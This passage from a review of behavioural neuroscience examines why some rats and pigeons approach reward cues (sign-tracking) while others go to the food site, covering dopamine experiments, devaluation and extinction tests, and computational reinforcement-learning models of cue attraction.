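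Gillis and Morrison then stopped delivering pellets to seven of the rats. About half of the neurons that had responded to the cue gradually stopped responding. This took longer in sign-trackers, which were also slower to give up their usual behaviour. *Excitatory and Inhibitory Signaling in the Nucleus Accumbens Encode Different Aspects* adds that neurons that fire less at the cue continue to do so after the food stops. Since these reductions depend relatively little on dopamine receptors, a drop in dopamine could explain why only the increases in firing fade.

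### Switching dopamine neurons on and off

Dopamine blockers act for hours, so they can't separate the effects of dopamine released at the lever from those of dopamine released at the pellet. Optogenetics can, because it lets researchers excite or silence chosen neurons for only a few seconds. They genetically modify the neurons to respond to light, then deliver the light through an optical fibre. Heck, Quertemont and Anselme (2026), in *Motivation, attention, and uncertainty*, report that silencing midbrain dopamine neurons while the cue is present disrupts the learning of sign-tracking but not of goal-tracking.

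This supports the incentive-salience hypothesis, but prediction-error theory may also be able to explain it. Silencing dopamine neurons may act as a negative prediction error, as though an expected reward had failed to arrive. Roughley and Killcross cite Chang and colleagues (2016), who found that brief silencing did have this effect. On that account, the light repeatedly lowered the lever's value, so the lever never became worth approaching. This does not easily explain the goal-trackers' behavior, however, because lowering the lever's value should also have weakened their expectation of food. The explanation works only if goal-trackers learn about the lever in some way that does not depend on this signal.

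Other experiments suggest that dopamine helps animals learn about events that don't attract them. Roughley and Killcross describe work by Sharpe and colleagues in which rats learned that one neutral event follows another. Neither event had ever come with a reward, so the rats had no reason to want either, but the learning still depended on dopamine activity. This is hard to explain if dopamine only makes reward cues attractive.

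Activating dopamine neurons gives less decisive results. In *Sensory Cues Potentiate VTA Dopamine Mediated Reinforcement*, Wolff and Saunders (2024) let rats stimulate their own dopamine neurons with light. The rats kept doing so without an outside cue, but did it far more when a cue accompanied the stimulation. The stimulation could have taught them to repeat the action, made the cue attractive, or both.

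Chemogenetics, a slower method, uses a drug to control modified neurons for the length of a session. In *Mesolimbic dopamine projections mediate cue-motivated reward seeking but not reward retrieval*, rats learned that one sound signalled food and, separately, learned to press a lever for food. Inhibiting their dopamine neurons weakened the sound's power to make them press but largely spared their tendency to check the food cup afterwards. Here too, although the cue was a sound, the behaviour it motivated depended on dopamine more than going to the cup did.

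### A brake from the cortex

Goal-trackers may be able to find the lever attractive but hold that attraction back. In 2014, *A potential role for the paraventricular nucleus of the thalamus* proposed that goal-tracking depends on signals from the prelimbic cortex, at the front of the brain, to a small structure in the thalamus that influences dopamine in the accumbens. *The paraventricular thalamus is a critical mediator of top-down control* tested this pathway with chemogenetics. Inhibiting it in goal-trackers made the lever more attractive to them and raised dopamine in the shell of the accumbens, while stimulating it in sign-trackers made the lever less attractive.

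Heck and colleagues describe related evidence about acetylcholine, another signalling chemical. Sign-trackers have less of it in the cortex during tasks that require sustained attention, and drugs that block it can prevent rats from developing goal-tracking. A goal-tracker's flat dopamine response to the lever may therefore partly reflect control from the cortex. If the cortex restrains attraction to some cues more than others, that would explain why the same rat can treat a lever only as information but find a tone worth working for. These experiments did not test that explanation.

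### The dispute in 2026

Heck and colleagues mainly favor incentive salience, but they draw a sharper contrast between the groups than the 2011 recordings of Flagel and colleagues support. They write that goal-trackers release little or no dopamine above baseline when the cue appears. In the 2011 recordings, goal-trackers did show a dopamine response to the lever, but it did not grow with training. A small, steady response fits better with some role for dopamine in goal-tracking than no response would.

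A simple prediction-error account has difficulty explaining how rats respond to uncertain rewards. If food follows the lever on only half of the trials, the lever's value should settle near half that of a lever that always brings food, and its appearance should produce a smaller prediction error. Yet rats tend to contact the uncertain lever more, and Heck and colleagues report that uncertainty also increases dopamine release in sign-trackers. One explanation they discuss is that an uncertain pellet is never fully expected, so each one still produces a sizeable prediction error, which may keep dopamine high as though learning were unfinished. Other explanations are that uncertainty makes animals work harder or seek information that would reduce it.

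Neither hypothesis now looks easy to defend as a full account of dopamine's role. If dopamine carried one prediction error for all reward learning, the dopamine response in goal-trackers should have shifted from the pellet to the lever. If it only made cues attractive, blocking D1 receptors should not have stopped rats from learning what clicks predict. Heck and colleagues describe attempts to combine the two hypotheses, in which dopamine prediction errors build up a cue's attraction in sign-trackers while goal-trackers rely more on model-based learning. These combined accounts fit the recordings and the 2011 blocker experiment well, but the D1 result suggests that learning to wait at the cup can also require dopamine.

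## Whether a cue is wanted for itself or for the reward it signals

If sign-trackers rely on stored values and goal-trackers on a model of what leads to what, only the goal-trackers should change their behaviour at once when the food becomes unpleasant. Researchers have tested this prediction many times, partly to find out whether an animal can want a cue "in itself". That phrase can mean at least three different things, and the test is relevant to only one of them.

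### Three claims in one phrase

Imagine a hungry diner who keeps looking at the kitchen door of a restaurant. Looking doesn't bring the meal any sooner, and the diner knows it. It doesn't follow that the diner would keep looking after a large meal, or after learning that the kitchen had closed for good. The corresponding claims about an animal are:

- It pursues the cue without expecting to gain anything by doing so.
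- The cue keeps its pull after the reward has lost its value.
- The cue keeps its pull after the reward has stopped following it.

To establish that an animal expects no gain from pursuing a cue, researchers have to show that it continues after learning that this brings nothing or loses it the reward. Pigeons that keep pecking in omission training come close, especially those that switch to a harmless key when they can, because they have evidently learned that pecking the original key loses them food. *Isolating the incentive salience of reward-associated stimuli* (Beckmann and Chow, 2015) adds some support from work on conditioned reinforcers. It compared several cues within the same animals and found that all were equally effective as signals, but only a lever that provoked sign-tracking was a robust conditioned reinforcer. Neither kind of experiment shows how the animals would have treated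 the cue if they had stopped wanting the food.

Testing whether an animal wants a cue for itself or for the reward it signals requires devaluation. The experimenter makes the reward unpleasant while the cue is absent, then presents the cue without the reward. The reward is withheld because an animal that tasted the unpleasant food after the cue could learn in the ordinary way to value the cue less. To test whether the cue still attracts the animal after the pairing ends, the experimenter uses extinction, presenting the cue repeatedly without the reward. The length of this test matters because any animal needs some trials to learn that the food has stopped.

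A cue's stored value would survive devaluation of the reward but would fall during extinction, when the cue appears without the reward. Suppose a lever has a value of 0.8 and the animal corrects a tenth of each prediction error. Making the food unpleasant somewhere else produces no prediction error for the lever, so its value stays at 0.8. Each time the lever appears without food, its value falls by a tenth of its current level, to about 0.28 after 10 trials and 0.10 after 20. An animal can therefore value the lever only because food used to follow it, even if it ignores what the food is worth now.

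### Sucrose that made rats ill

In *Sign Tracking, but Not Goal Tracking, is Resistant to Outcome Devaluation*, Morrison, Bamkole and Nicola (2015) trained 48 male rats with a lever that came out for 8 seconds under a flashing light, followed by a drop of sucrose solution in a nearby cup. After 7 or 15 sessions of 25 trials, they divided the rats into two groups that behaved alike. Rats in the devaluation group drank sucrose in their home cages and then immediately got an injection of lithium chloride, which made them ill. The control rats got the same injection a day before their sucrose, so they had no reason to connect the sucrose with the illness.

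All the rats then had 20 trials with the lever and no sucrose. Morrison and colleagues analysed only the first 10, to limit the effect of the missing sucrose. No rat had tasted sucrose in the test chamber since the illness, so the groups could differ only if the rats combined two things they had learned separately, that the lever signals sucrose and that sucrose makes them ill. A few hours later, the rats in the devaluation group drank very little sucrose in their home cages, and many drank none.

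In the lever test, these rats pressed the lever more than they had during training. They also tended to visit the cup less, but the decrease fell just short of significance after correction for multiple comparisons. Neither behaviour changed reliably in the control rats.

The changes came almost entirely from rats that had preferred the cup. Morrison and colleagues split the rats at the median of the conditioned approach index, which gave 12 sign-trackers and 12 goal-trackers in each group. Devaluation made the goal-trackers press the lever more and tend to visit the cup less, but it did not reliably change either behaviour in the sign-trackers. In the devaluation group, a rat's index during training accounted for 40% of the variation in how far its index later shifted, compared with almost none in the control group.

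The extra pressing is weak evidence that spoiling the food makes a lever more attractive, because goal-trackers had less reason to visit the cup and so may have had more time to press the lever. The median index was also only −0.466, so the "sign-trackers" included rats that mostly visited the cup, and few of the 48 rats would have counted as sign-trackers in most other laboratories. Morrison and colleagues mention the liquid reward and the strain of rat as possible reasons for the low number. The liquid reward is unlikely to explain the main result, however, because *Increased Goal Tracking in Adolescent Rats Is Goal-Directed and Not Habit-Like* reports that devaluation also reduced goal-tracking but not sign-tracking in adult rats trained with sugar pellets.

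The sign-trackers also kept visiting the cup after sucrose had become unpleasant. Morrison and colleagues suggest that the cup itself had become attractive to them, much as the lever had. If so, researchers can't tell from where a rat goes whether the food's current value controls its behaviour.

Evidence from a different task suggests that the insensitivity may depend more on the rat than on the lever. In *Individual variability in behavioral flexibility predicts sign-tracking tendency*, rats learned that a light signalled food, then that the food made them ill, and only afterwards had lever training. The rats that later became sign-trackers had kept going to the food cup when the light came on, while the others had gone less. Both groups had learned the two facts equally well, so the future sign-trackers seem to have failed to combine them.

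### Why other sign-trackers did lose interest

In *Sign-tracking is an expectancy-mediated behavior that relies on prediction error mechanisms*, Derman, Schneider and colleagues (2018) found in two experiments that sign-tracking fell after they paired the food with illness. Cinotti, Marchand and colleagues (2019), in *Impacts of inter-trial interval duration on a computational model*, point out that the study had no goal-trackers for comparison. The experiments therefore show that sign-tracking can depend on the food's current value, but not whether it depends on that value as much as goal-tracking does.

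The amount of training may explain part of the conflict. Derman's rats had 12 sessions with each of two levers, 24 in all, whereas two-thirds of Morrison's had only 7. *Effects of Limited and Extended Pavlovian Training on Devaluation Sensitivity* tested the effect of training directly, letting rats eat their fill of the food before the test. Sated sign-trackers approached the lever less only if they had had extended training. Theories of habit predict the opposite, that practice makes behaviour less sensitive to the value of its reward. Training is not the whole explanation, though, because Morrison and colleagues found no difference between their rats with 7 sessions and those with 15.

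Another suggestion is that rats attend more to what each lever signals when they have to keep track of two. Morrison and colleagues proposed this for an older experiment by Cleland and Davey, in which the experimenters repeatedly swapped which of two levers went with which of two rewards. However, *The Origins of Individual Differences in How Learning Is Expressed in Rats* also used one lever for pellets and another for sucrose, and later reviewers count it among the studies in which sign-tracking resisted devaluation.

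The best-supported explanation concerns where the rats became ill. In *Sign-tracking behavior is sensitive to outcome devaluation in a devaluation context-dependent manner*, Amaya, Stott and Smith (2020) trained 16 rats for 12 sessions with one lever that signalled two grain pellets and another that signalled nothing. Eight rats then became ill after eating the pellets, at first in transport boxes and later in the test chamber. The other eight received harmless saline injections. When the first eight moved from the boxes to the chamber, they ate more pellets again, suggesting that the aversion was partly tied to the boxes. After further illness in the chamber, they ate hardly any.

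This time sign-tracking fell. From the test before devaluation to the test after it, the change in pressing was about 32 presses a minute lower in the rats that had been ill than in the controls. A similar gap appeared when pellets followed the lever again. Amaya and colleagues found that illness in the chamber without pellets did not account for the fall, so a general dislike of the chamber probably doesn't explain it. They also found the effect with a single lever, so rats don't need a second one to become sensitive to the food's value. When the illness happened elsewhere and the aversion did not carry over to the chamber, sign-tracking stayed high.

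This exposes a gap in Morrison's experiment. The rats became ill in their home cages, and the drinking test that confirmed their aversion took place there too. That test showed that they would refuse sucrose at home, but not that they would refuse it in the test chamber. Some of the aversion must have carried over, though, because the goal-trackers changed their behaviour in the chamber.

*Excitatory and Inhibitory Signaling in the Nucleus Accumbens Encode Different Aspects* comes from a group that had earlier found sign-tracking insensitive to devaluation of the food. This time the group used the newer procedure, and four or five pairings of food with illness in the test chamber greatly reduced both sign-tracking and goal-tracking. The researchers argue that sign-tracking may still be less sensitive than goal-tracking, because goal-tracking also falls after weaker treatments, such as pairing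 the food with illness in another place or giving a large meal of it before the test.

The effect of the large meal is hard to explain by place, because a rat that has just eaten its fill is still full when it enters the chamber. Yet sign-trackers with limited training kept approaching the lever. *Inactivation of the Basolateral Amygdala to Insular Cortex Pathway Makes Sign-Tracking Sensitive* reports that silencing a pathway from the amygdala to the insular cortex, a region involved in taste, made sign-tracking sensitive to the food's value. Apparently, these rats had the information about the food all along, but the active pathway kept it from guiding their approach to the lever.

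In the devaluation studies, sign-trackers' behaviour was slower to reflect a loss in the food's value, and whether it reflected the loss at all depended on the amount of training and on where the food became unpleasant. These results don't support the idea that sign-trackers are indifferent to the food's value.

### A lever that signals salt

In 2013 Kent Berridge and Mike Robinson (not Terry Robinson, whose laboratory ran the lever tests) did the reverse of devaluation by making a bad outcome good. As Heck and colleagues describe the experiment, a lever signalled that very salty water was about to enter the rat's mouth. The rats found this unpleasant and learned to avoid the lever. The experimenters then depleted the rats of salt. When the lever next came out, the rats were drawn to it at once, before they had tasted the salty water while short of salt.

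A fixed stored value can't produce this result. If training had left the lever with a value of −0.6, the value should still have been −0.6 after salt depletion, because the rats had experienced no outcome since then. They should have kept away from the lever until they had tasted the salt a few times and learned otherwise. Amplifying every stored value during salt depletion wouldn't explain the result either, because a larger negative value would have driven the rats further away.

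So the rats must have combined what the lever signalled with the current state of their bodies. This looks like model-based learning, but a simple version of that does not easily explain the result either. A rat that remembers that salt follows the lever still needs to know what salt is worth now, and it had only ever found the salty water unpleasant. The new value had to come from the body's need, without any experience of salt satisfying it. The next section describes attempts to express this as a formula.

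The experiment is strong evidence that a cue's pull, once acquired, can still depend closely on the reward it signals. The same lever repelled or attracted the same rats depending on whether they needed what it signalled. This doesn't show that approaching the lever was sensible, though. The rats gained nothing by it, since the salty water came whatever they did.

Sign-tracking responds instantly to a salt shortage but not always to illness or a full stomach. Part of the reason may be that a rat's need for salt persists in every chamber, whereas the rat may connect an aversion with the place where it fell ill. That would not explain the result for fullness, which also persists from chamber to chamber. Bodily need may therefore make a cue attractive faster than loss of appetite makes it unattractive, although no single experiment here compared the two effects in the same rats.

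### After the food stops

In 1937 the psychologist Gordon Allport proposed that human motives can outlive whatever first produced them, an idea he called functional autonomy. In one of his examples, a man goes to sea to earn a living and comes to love it. Years later, as a wealthy banker, he still longs for the sea, though he no longer needs a sailor's wages or earns them. If a rat's attraction to a lever could last indefinitely after the food stopped, it would resemble the banker's longing.

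The closest animal evidence comes from extinction, in which rewards stop. In *Rats that sign-track are resistant to Pavlovian but not instrumental extinction*, Ahrens, Singer and colleagues (2016) sorted rats by their response to a lever that signalled food. Sign-trackers were slower than goal-trackers to give up their response to the lever once the food stopped, but they were not especially persistent when the reward had depended on an action. Their persistence with the lever therefore reflected something about the cue, or about how they learned its value, and not just a general slowness to change.

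Other experiments also show that sign-tracking outlasts goal-tracking, but slow fading does not mean that the cue is wanted independently of the reward. In the calculation above, a learner that corrected a tenth of each error had a lever value of 0.10 after 20 trials without food. One that corrected only a fiftieth would still have a value of 0.53, which could easily look like a lasting attachment in a short test, but the value would fall to 0.11 after 100 trials. Heck and colleagues cite a modelling study in which individuals classed as sign-trackers did update the value of cues unusually slowly. A slow learner of this kind is still losing its original motive and has not acquired a new one.

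Video recordings suggest that the loss can be complete. In *Behavioral microanalyses refine sign-tracking characterization and uncover different response dynamics*, Smith compared extinction with omission training, in which moving the lever cancelled the food. Automatically counted lever presses fell in much the same way under both procedures. On video, sign-tracking disappeared during extinction, but during omission many rats kept sniffing or biting the lever while moving it less often.

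This contrast is useful because food still followed the lever on some omission trials but never during extinction. The lever seems to have kept its attraction as long as it still sometimes signalled food. The omission result is weaker evidence that rats persist even when doing so loses them food, because only moving the lever cancelled the food, and a rat could sniff the lever and still be fed.

Smith's recordings also raise a problem for the devaluation studies, most of which counted lever presses. Some rats bit and grabbed the lever but hardly ever moved it far enough to register a press. A fall in presses after illness could therefore mean that the rats left the lever alone, or that they still approached it but no longer treated it as something to eat. Video from a devaluation test in the original chamber could show which happened.

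### When food follows only sometimes

Rats contact a lever more when food follows it unreliably, although the unreliability should lower the lever's value. Researchers call this the partial reinforcement acquisition effect and have found it in several species. Animals also respond more to a cue when the gaps between trials vary unpredictably than when they are fixed.

Heck and colleagues report that goal-tracking tends to weaken when a cue becomes a less reliable signal of food. If the cue is a light or tone, animals visit the food dish less. If it is a lever, many rats turn to sign-tracking instead, so a drop in the chance of food can strengthen approach to the cue.

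Animals almost never choose an uncertain reward over a certain one. A rat may press an unreliable lever more vigorously than a reliable one and still prefer the reliable one when it has a choice. How hard an animal pursues a cue is therefore a poor measure of how much it values the reward the cue signals.

However, this doesn't show that the animal wants the cue for itself. Heck and colleagues suggest that an unreliable cue works partly as a challenge, which releases stress hormones and makes the animal try harder. They also compare the rat to a dog whose owner pretends to throw a ball and hides it. The dog stops staring at the owner's hand and starts searching the surroundings. If a rat inspects an unreliable lever to find out whether food is coming, it expects to gain information. In autoshaping it would be mistaken, because the rat can't learn anything about the pellet by touching the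 lever, but it would still be touching the lever for information.

Uncertain rewards can have a lasting effect on how animals respond to cues. In one experiment that Heck and colleagues describe, rats that began with highly uncertain rewards later responded more vigorously to cues, whatever their recent conditions. In another, pigeons trained with uncertain rewards pecked far more than pigeons trained with predictable ones, and continued to do so when a new cue replaced the old one. These effects look like a general increase in responsiveness to cues, because a pigeon that wanted one particular light for itself would have no reason to treat a new one the same way.

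Unreliable food also makes extinction harder to detect. A single miss is unusual if food has followed every presentation of the lever, but if it has followed a random half of them, five misses in a row will happen by chance in about one of every 32 runs of five trials. Some persistence after uncertain training may therefore come from a reasonable delay in noticing the change.

The table sets the three claims against the animal evidence.

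| Claim | What would establish it | Evidence in favour | Evidence against, and limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| The animal pursues the cue without expecting to gain by it | Pursuit continues after the animal has learned that it brings nothing or loses the reward | Many pigeons keep pecking when pecks cancel their food; sign-trackers learn a new action to obtain a lever | In one laboratory omission training almost abolished pecking; rats can sniff a lever without losing food; some approach may be a search for information |
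| The pull survives loss of the reward's value | Pursuit continues when the reward has clearly lost its value in the place where the test happens | Sign-tracking persisted after illness in the home cage and, with limited training, after a large meal | Sign-tracking fell after illness in the test chamber and after extended training; salt depletion instantly reversed rats' response to a lever |
| The pull survives the end of the pairing | Pursuit continues without limit after ample chance to learn that the reward has stopped | Sign-tracking fades more slowly than goal-tracking; early uncertainty has lasting effects | Sign-tracking does fade, and on video it disappeared; slow learning can explain the delay |

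## Computational models of cue attraction

A model of sign-tracking needs a rule that turns values into movements, in addition to the prediction-error formula. The obvious rule is to go wherever the expected reward is greatest, but this sends every simulated rat to the food cup. Models of cue attraction differ mainly in how they get a simulated animal to approach the cue instead.

### Why a standard learner goes to the food cup

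*Modelling Individual Differences in the Form of Pavlovian Conditioned Approach Responses* (Lesaint, Sigaud and colleagues, 2014), a companion to their pigeon paper, reduces each trial of the lever test to a few steps. When the lever appears, the simulated rat goes to it, goes to the cup or explores. When the pellet drops, a rat at the cup can eat at once, but a rat at the lever has to walk to the cup first, so sign-tracking takes one more step.

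That step matters because a delayed reward is worth less. Suppose the pellet is worth 1 and the discount factor γ is 0.9. If going to the cup leaves the rat one step from eating, it is worth 0.9. Going to the lever leaves the rat two steps away, so it is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Modellers often express this difference as an advantage, A, the value of an action minus the value of the best action available. Here A is 0 for the cup and 0.81 − 0.9 = −0.09 for the lever.

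A model-based learner computes these numbers, and an ordinary model-free learner reaches the same ones after enough trials. Lesaint and colleagues combined the two in varying proportions, but no mixture produced sign-trackers, because both systems favoured the cup. Relying on stored values is therefore not enough to make a rat sign-track.

### Values attached to objects

Their remedy was to change what the stored values belong to. An ordinary model-free learner values whole situations, such as being beside the cup while the lever is out. In the new system, each value belongs to a single object, which modellers call a feature, and stays with it from one situation to the next. When the rat acts on an object f, the object's value changes as follows:

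V(f) ← V(f) + α[r + γ max V(f′) − V(f)]

The arrow means that the result on the right replaces the old value. The brackets contain the prediction error, in which max V(f′) is the highest value among the objects the rat could act on next. The learning rate α (alpha) is the fraction of the error that the rat corrects. Only the object the rat acts on changes in value.

Assigning values to objects puts the cup at a disadvantage to the lever. The lever is present only when food is coming, but the cup is always there, and rats that check it between trials find it empty. These checks lower the cup's value, which is still low when the lever next appears. The model reduces the cup's value by a fixed proportion between trials instead of simulating each check.

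The rat's preference for an action, P, combines the two systems:

P = (1 − ω)A + ωV

A is the action's model-based advantage, and V is the value of the object it involves. The weight ω (omega), a number between 0 and 1, sets how much the object values count. Suppose the lever has a value of 0.9 and the cup, which the rat often finds empty, has a value of 0.15. The table gives the preferences of two rats that differ only in ω.

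| ω | Preference for the lever | Preference for the cup | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.95 × (−0.09) + 0.05 × 0.9 = −0.0405 | 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 0.15 = 0.0075 | Goal-tracking |
| 0.9 | 0.1 × (−0.09) + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.801 | 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 0.15 = 0.135 | Sign-tracking |

Both rats know that the cup is the quicker route to the pellet, and both value the lever equally. With these numbers, the preference switches from cup to lever when ω is about 0.11. The threshold is this low because the detour adds only one step. If the lever were much farther from the cup, a rat would need a higher ω to prefer it.

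The model turns preferences into probabilities with a rule called softmax, in which the chance of choosing an action is proportional to e^(P/τ). The temperature τ (tau) controls how random the choice is. If τ is 0.15 and the lever and cup are the only options, the rat with ω at 0.9 goes to the lever on 99% of trials. The other rat goes to the cup on only 58%, because it only slightly prefers the cup. A consistent goal-tracker would need a lower temperature or a larger penalty for the detour.

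### Fitting the rats

Lesaint and colleagues used a genetic algorithm to find parameters that matched how often sign-trackers, goal-trackers and intermediates visited the lever and the cup. The algorithm started with 200 parameter sets and varied and recombined the better ones for 1,000 generations. The researchers then chose among the best sets by eye. The fit was closest when each group had its own parameters, but varying only ω also reproduced the main differences between groups.

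They then simulated the dopamine recordings and drug experiments without adjusting the parameters again. The model's success is more impressive than if they had fitted each result separately, but it was not a prediction, because they designed the model to explain those results.

To compare the model with the recordings, they treated the prediction error for objects as the dopamine signal. In the example above, the pellet produces an error of 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 in a sign-tracker, because it has been acting on the lever, and 1 − 0.15 = 0.85 in a goal-tracker, because it has been acting on the cup. The goal-tracker's dopamine therefore keeps responding to the pellet, even though its model-based system fully predicts the food. On this account, the 2011 recordings of Flagel and colleagues are compatible with a dopamine prediction error after all, because the error reflects the value of the cup and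 is a poor measure of whether the rat knows that food is coming.

The model may also explain why sign-trackers work harder than goal-trackers to make the lever appear. In the full simulations, goal-trackers seldom act on the lever, so its value stays lower for them than for sign-trackers. Sign-trackers therefore have more reason to repeat an action that produces the lever, at least until they learn that no food follows.

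In the simulation of the experiment in which rats learned under flupenthixol, the drug shrinks prediction errors and makes choices more random. The sign-trackers learn almost nothing about the lever. The goal-trackers' model-based system keeps learning, and they go to the cup once the drug is gone. However, the drug spares this system only because Lesaint and colleagues assumed that dopamine plays no part in its learning, even though it too learns by correcting the difference between the reward it expects from an action and the reward it gets.

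They tested several other combinations to see which parts of the model mattered.

| Systems combined | Sign- and goal-tracking | Dopamine recordings | Learning under flupenthixol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-based and object values | Reproduced | Reproduced | Reproduced |
| Ordinary model-free and object values | Reproduced | Reproduced | Failed |
| Ordinary model-free and a bias towards the lever | Reproduced | Failed | Failed |
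| Ordinary model-free and biases towards both lever and cup | Reproduced | Failed | Failed |
| Model-based and ordinary model-free | Failed | Not pursued | Not pursued |

Four of the five combinations can produce both kinds of rat, so reproducing the behaviour is only weak evidence for any of them. The dopamine recordings support object values. Only the flupenthixol experiment supports a model-based system over an ordinary model-free one.

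Roughley and Killcross's later finding is therefore hard to reconcile with the model. When they blocked D1 receptors, rats failed to learn to visit the cup at the sound of clicks, although model-based learning should have survived. A defender of the model could reply that these rats had a high ω, since they came from a source where nearly all rats sign-track to a lever. Such rats would visit the cup because of its object value, which they need dopamine to learn.

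The model does less well with rats that have already learned. When Saunders and Robinson infused flupenthixol into the accumbens core, lever approach fell and cup approach changed little. In the simulation, cup approach rises. A real rat can choose to do nothing, but softmax always selects some action, so when the lever becomes less attractive, every alternative becomes more likely. The simulated rats also need new trials before the drug affects them, whereas the real ones approached the lever less from the first trial.

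### Pigeons and a built-in bias to peck

An earlier model, from *The misbehavior of value and the discipline of the will* (2006) by Peter Dayan and colleagues, explained omission training by combining an ordinary learner with a built-in Pavlovian bias towards acting. According to Lesaint and colleagues, this bias adds the average reward in the experiment to the value of pecking, regardless of what pecking actually does.

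This push to peck weakens as the bird loses meals. Suppose a meal is worth 1, so that a peck that cancels it has an advantage of −1, and holding back has an advantage of 0. If the push has a weight of 0.6 and the advantage has the remaining 0.4, pecking wins when −0.4 + 0.6 × (average reward) is above zero, or when the average reward is above about 0.67. A bird that gets more than about two-thirds of its meals therefore starts to peck, loses food and is pushed less. It would end up losing roughly a third of its meals.

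The 2006 model can reproduce the basic result of omission training, and changing its weights makes the simulated birds more or less persistent. But it can't easily explain why Williams and Williams's pigeons switched to a harmless key, because a general push towards pecking doesn't favour one light over another. Such a push also doesn't explain why the birds preferred a light that came on with each trial to one that was always lit.

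Object values account for both results. Food always follows the harmless light unless the bird pecks the other key, but it follows the food-cancelling light only when the bird doesn't peck that light. The harmless light therefore becomes more valuable and attracts the pecks. When the experimenters swap the two keys' roles, the newly harmless light becomes the more valuable one after a few trials, and the simulated birds switch to pecking it.

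In these hand-tuned simulations, Lesaint and colleagues gave persistent birds an ω of 0.9 and restrained birds an ω of 0.2. The two kinds of bird otherwise differed only in one starting value. With the same simple advantages as above, the preference for pecking in a bird with ω at 0.9 is −0.1 + 0.9V, which is positive once the light's value passes 0.11. With ω at 0.2, the preference is −0.8 + 0.2V, which stays negative even if the light is worth as much as the food. In the full simulation, where birds could also go to the feeder, the persistent birds lost almost half of the 50 meals in each session.

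To get this result, the researchers had to add an assumption to the rat model: a bird that stands beside the key without pecking gets no bonus from the key's value. Without this assumption, pecking and holding back would both gain ωV, the bonus would cancel out, and the model-based system would determine the choice. They justify the assumption with studies suggesting that people and animals are biased towards acting on something rather than refraining. The model therefore still depends on a bias towards acting, much like the one in the 2006 model, although the strength of the bias is now set by the object's value.

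They also acknowledge that the omission data don't require a model-based system, because a model-free learner would also learn that pecking the key cancels the food. Hiding the feeder between trials would test their account more sharply. The feeder should then keep more of its value and draw pigeons away from the key.

### Changing the time between trials

The model similarly predicts that more rats will goal-track when the gap between trials is shorter, because they have less time to find the cup empty and so the cup keeps more of its value. Some earlier studies had found weaker sign-tracking with short gaps, so the prediction was not entirely new.

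*Impacts of inter-trial interval duration on a computational model of sign-tracking* (Cinotti, Marchand and colleagues, 2019) used a learning rate of 0.03 and assumed that the cup loses 1% of its value in a short gap between trials and 10% in a long one. With these parameters, if each meal moves the cup's value 3% of the way towards 1, the value settles at about 0.75 with short gaps and 0.21 with long ones. The lever loses no value in either case.

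Lee, Gentry and colleagues tested the prediction in rats in *Manipulating the revision of reward value during the intertrial interval* (2018). Mehdi Khamassi, one of the model's developers, was among the researchers. As predicted, rats with longer gaps between trials sign-tracked more. They also released more dopamine both when the lever appeared and when the pellet arrived.

Cinotti and colleagues then simulated the experiment with 20 rats, giving each the same ω under both conditions. Behaviour shifted as expected, but entirely because of the object values. A simulated rat that used only the model-based system behaved much the same whatever the gap. They point out that the result supports object values but does not show that rats combine them with model-based learning.

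The dopamine results required a change to the model. In the original version, a sign-tracker that ate a pellet never updated the value of the cup it ate from, so the length of the gap had no effect on its response to the pellet. Cinotti and colleagues made eating update the cup's value. The simulated response to the pellet was then larger after long gaps, as in the rats.

The simulations still differed from the data in two ways. With long gaps, the simulated response to the pellet shrank slightly over training, but Lee and colleagues found no such decline. This difference may be too small to detect in real animals. With short gaps, the simulated response to the lever fell, while in the rats it didn't reliably change, which Cinotti and colleagues found hard to explain.

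The timing of approach within a trial is a more serious problem. After training with short gaps, the rats tended to visit the cup in the first four seconds of the lever's presentation and the lever in the last four. The original model allows only one choice per trial, so Cinotti and colleagues added a second. Their simulated rats did the reverse, visiting the cup more in the last four seconds, which makes sense if it helps to be there when the pellet drops. Cinotti and colleagues suggest that the real rats went to the lever because its value was still changing and they were uncertain about it. That is possible, but the explanation was proposed after the result, and the model has no term for uncertainty.

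They also worked without the rats' raw data and chose the effect of each gap by hand. The comparison therefore tests whether the model predicts the direction of each effect correctly, not its size.

A further prediction would better separate the two systems. Very short gaps between trials could turn every rat into a goal-tracker, because even a rat with a high ω would find the cup valuable, but very long gaps could never turn every rat into a sign-tracker, because rats that rely on the model-based system would still take the shorter route. If this is right, some apparent goal-trackers might sign-track if the trials were farther apart, and differences in timing could explain some of the variation between laboratories in the proportion of sign-trackers.

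The model also has to explain a result from Derman and colleagues. Rats that had learned to go to the cup at a sound were then slow to develop sign-tracking to a lever, as though the sound had already accounted for the food. This effect, called blocking, suggests that both responses draw on the same prediction error. Cinotti and colleagues reply that these rats may have been disposed to sign-track and gone to the cup only because they couldn't approach a sound. In that case, both responses would depend on object values.

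However, the formula doesn't directly produce blocking. It compares the food with the value of the object the rat is acting on, so a new lever with a value of 0 should still produce a large error, even if the sound predicts food well. The lever would fail to gain value only if the rats kept going to the cup and ignored it. Recording where the rats went when the sound and lever occurred together could show whether they ignored the lever.

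### Sign-trackers in a different task

If ω describes a lasting difference between rats, it should affect their choices in other tasks. In *Reward-Mediated, Model-Free Reinforcement-Learning Mechanisms in Pavlovian and Instrumental Tasks Are Related*, Moin Afshar, Cinotti and colleagues (2023) gave 20 male rats five days of lever training and then taught them a two-stage choice task. They excluded one rat because it nearly always chose the same lever.

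At the first stage, the rat pressed one of two levers. Each lever lit a particular pair of ports on 70% of trials and the other lever's usual pair on 30%. The rat then poked its nose into one of the lit ports, which might deliver sweetened milk. Each port's chance of delivering milk changed from time to time, so the rat had to keep learning.

The most informative trials are those in which a lever lights its less likely pair of ports and the rat gets milk. Suppose the left lever lights the ports that the right lever usually lights. A model-free learner will tend to press the left lever again, because milk followed that press. A model-based learner will switch to the right lever, which is more likely to light the same ports again.

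The rats' choices showed both tendencies. The more a rat had sign-tracked, the more a reward made it repeat its first choice, even when the unusual ports had lit up. Its sign-tracking score did not reliably predict how model-based its choices were. This is some evidence, from a task in which the lever press earns the reward, that sign-tracking is associated with model-free choice.

The link is narrower than the model implies. High and low sign-trackers differed in how often they repeated a choice after a reward, but not after an unrewarded trial. A learner guided by stored values should learn from unrewarded trials too. Sign-trackers may simply react more strongly to getting a reward.

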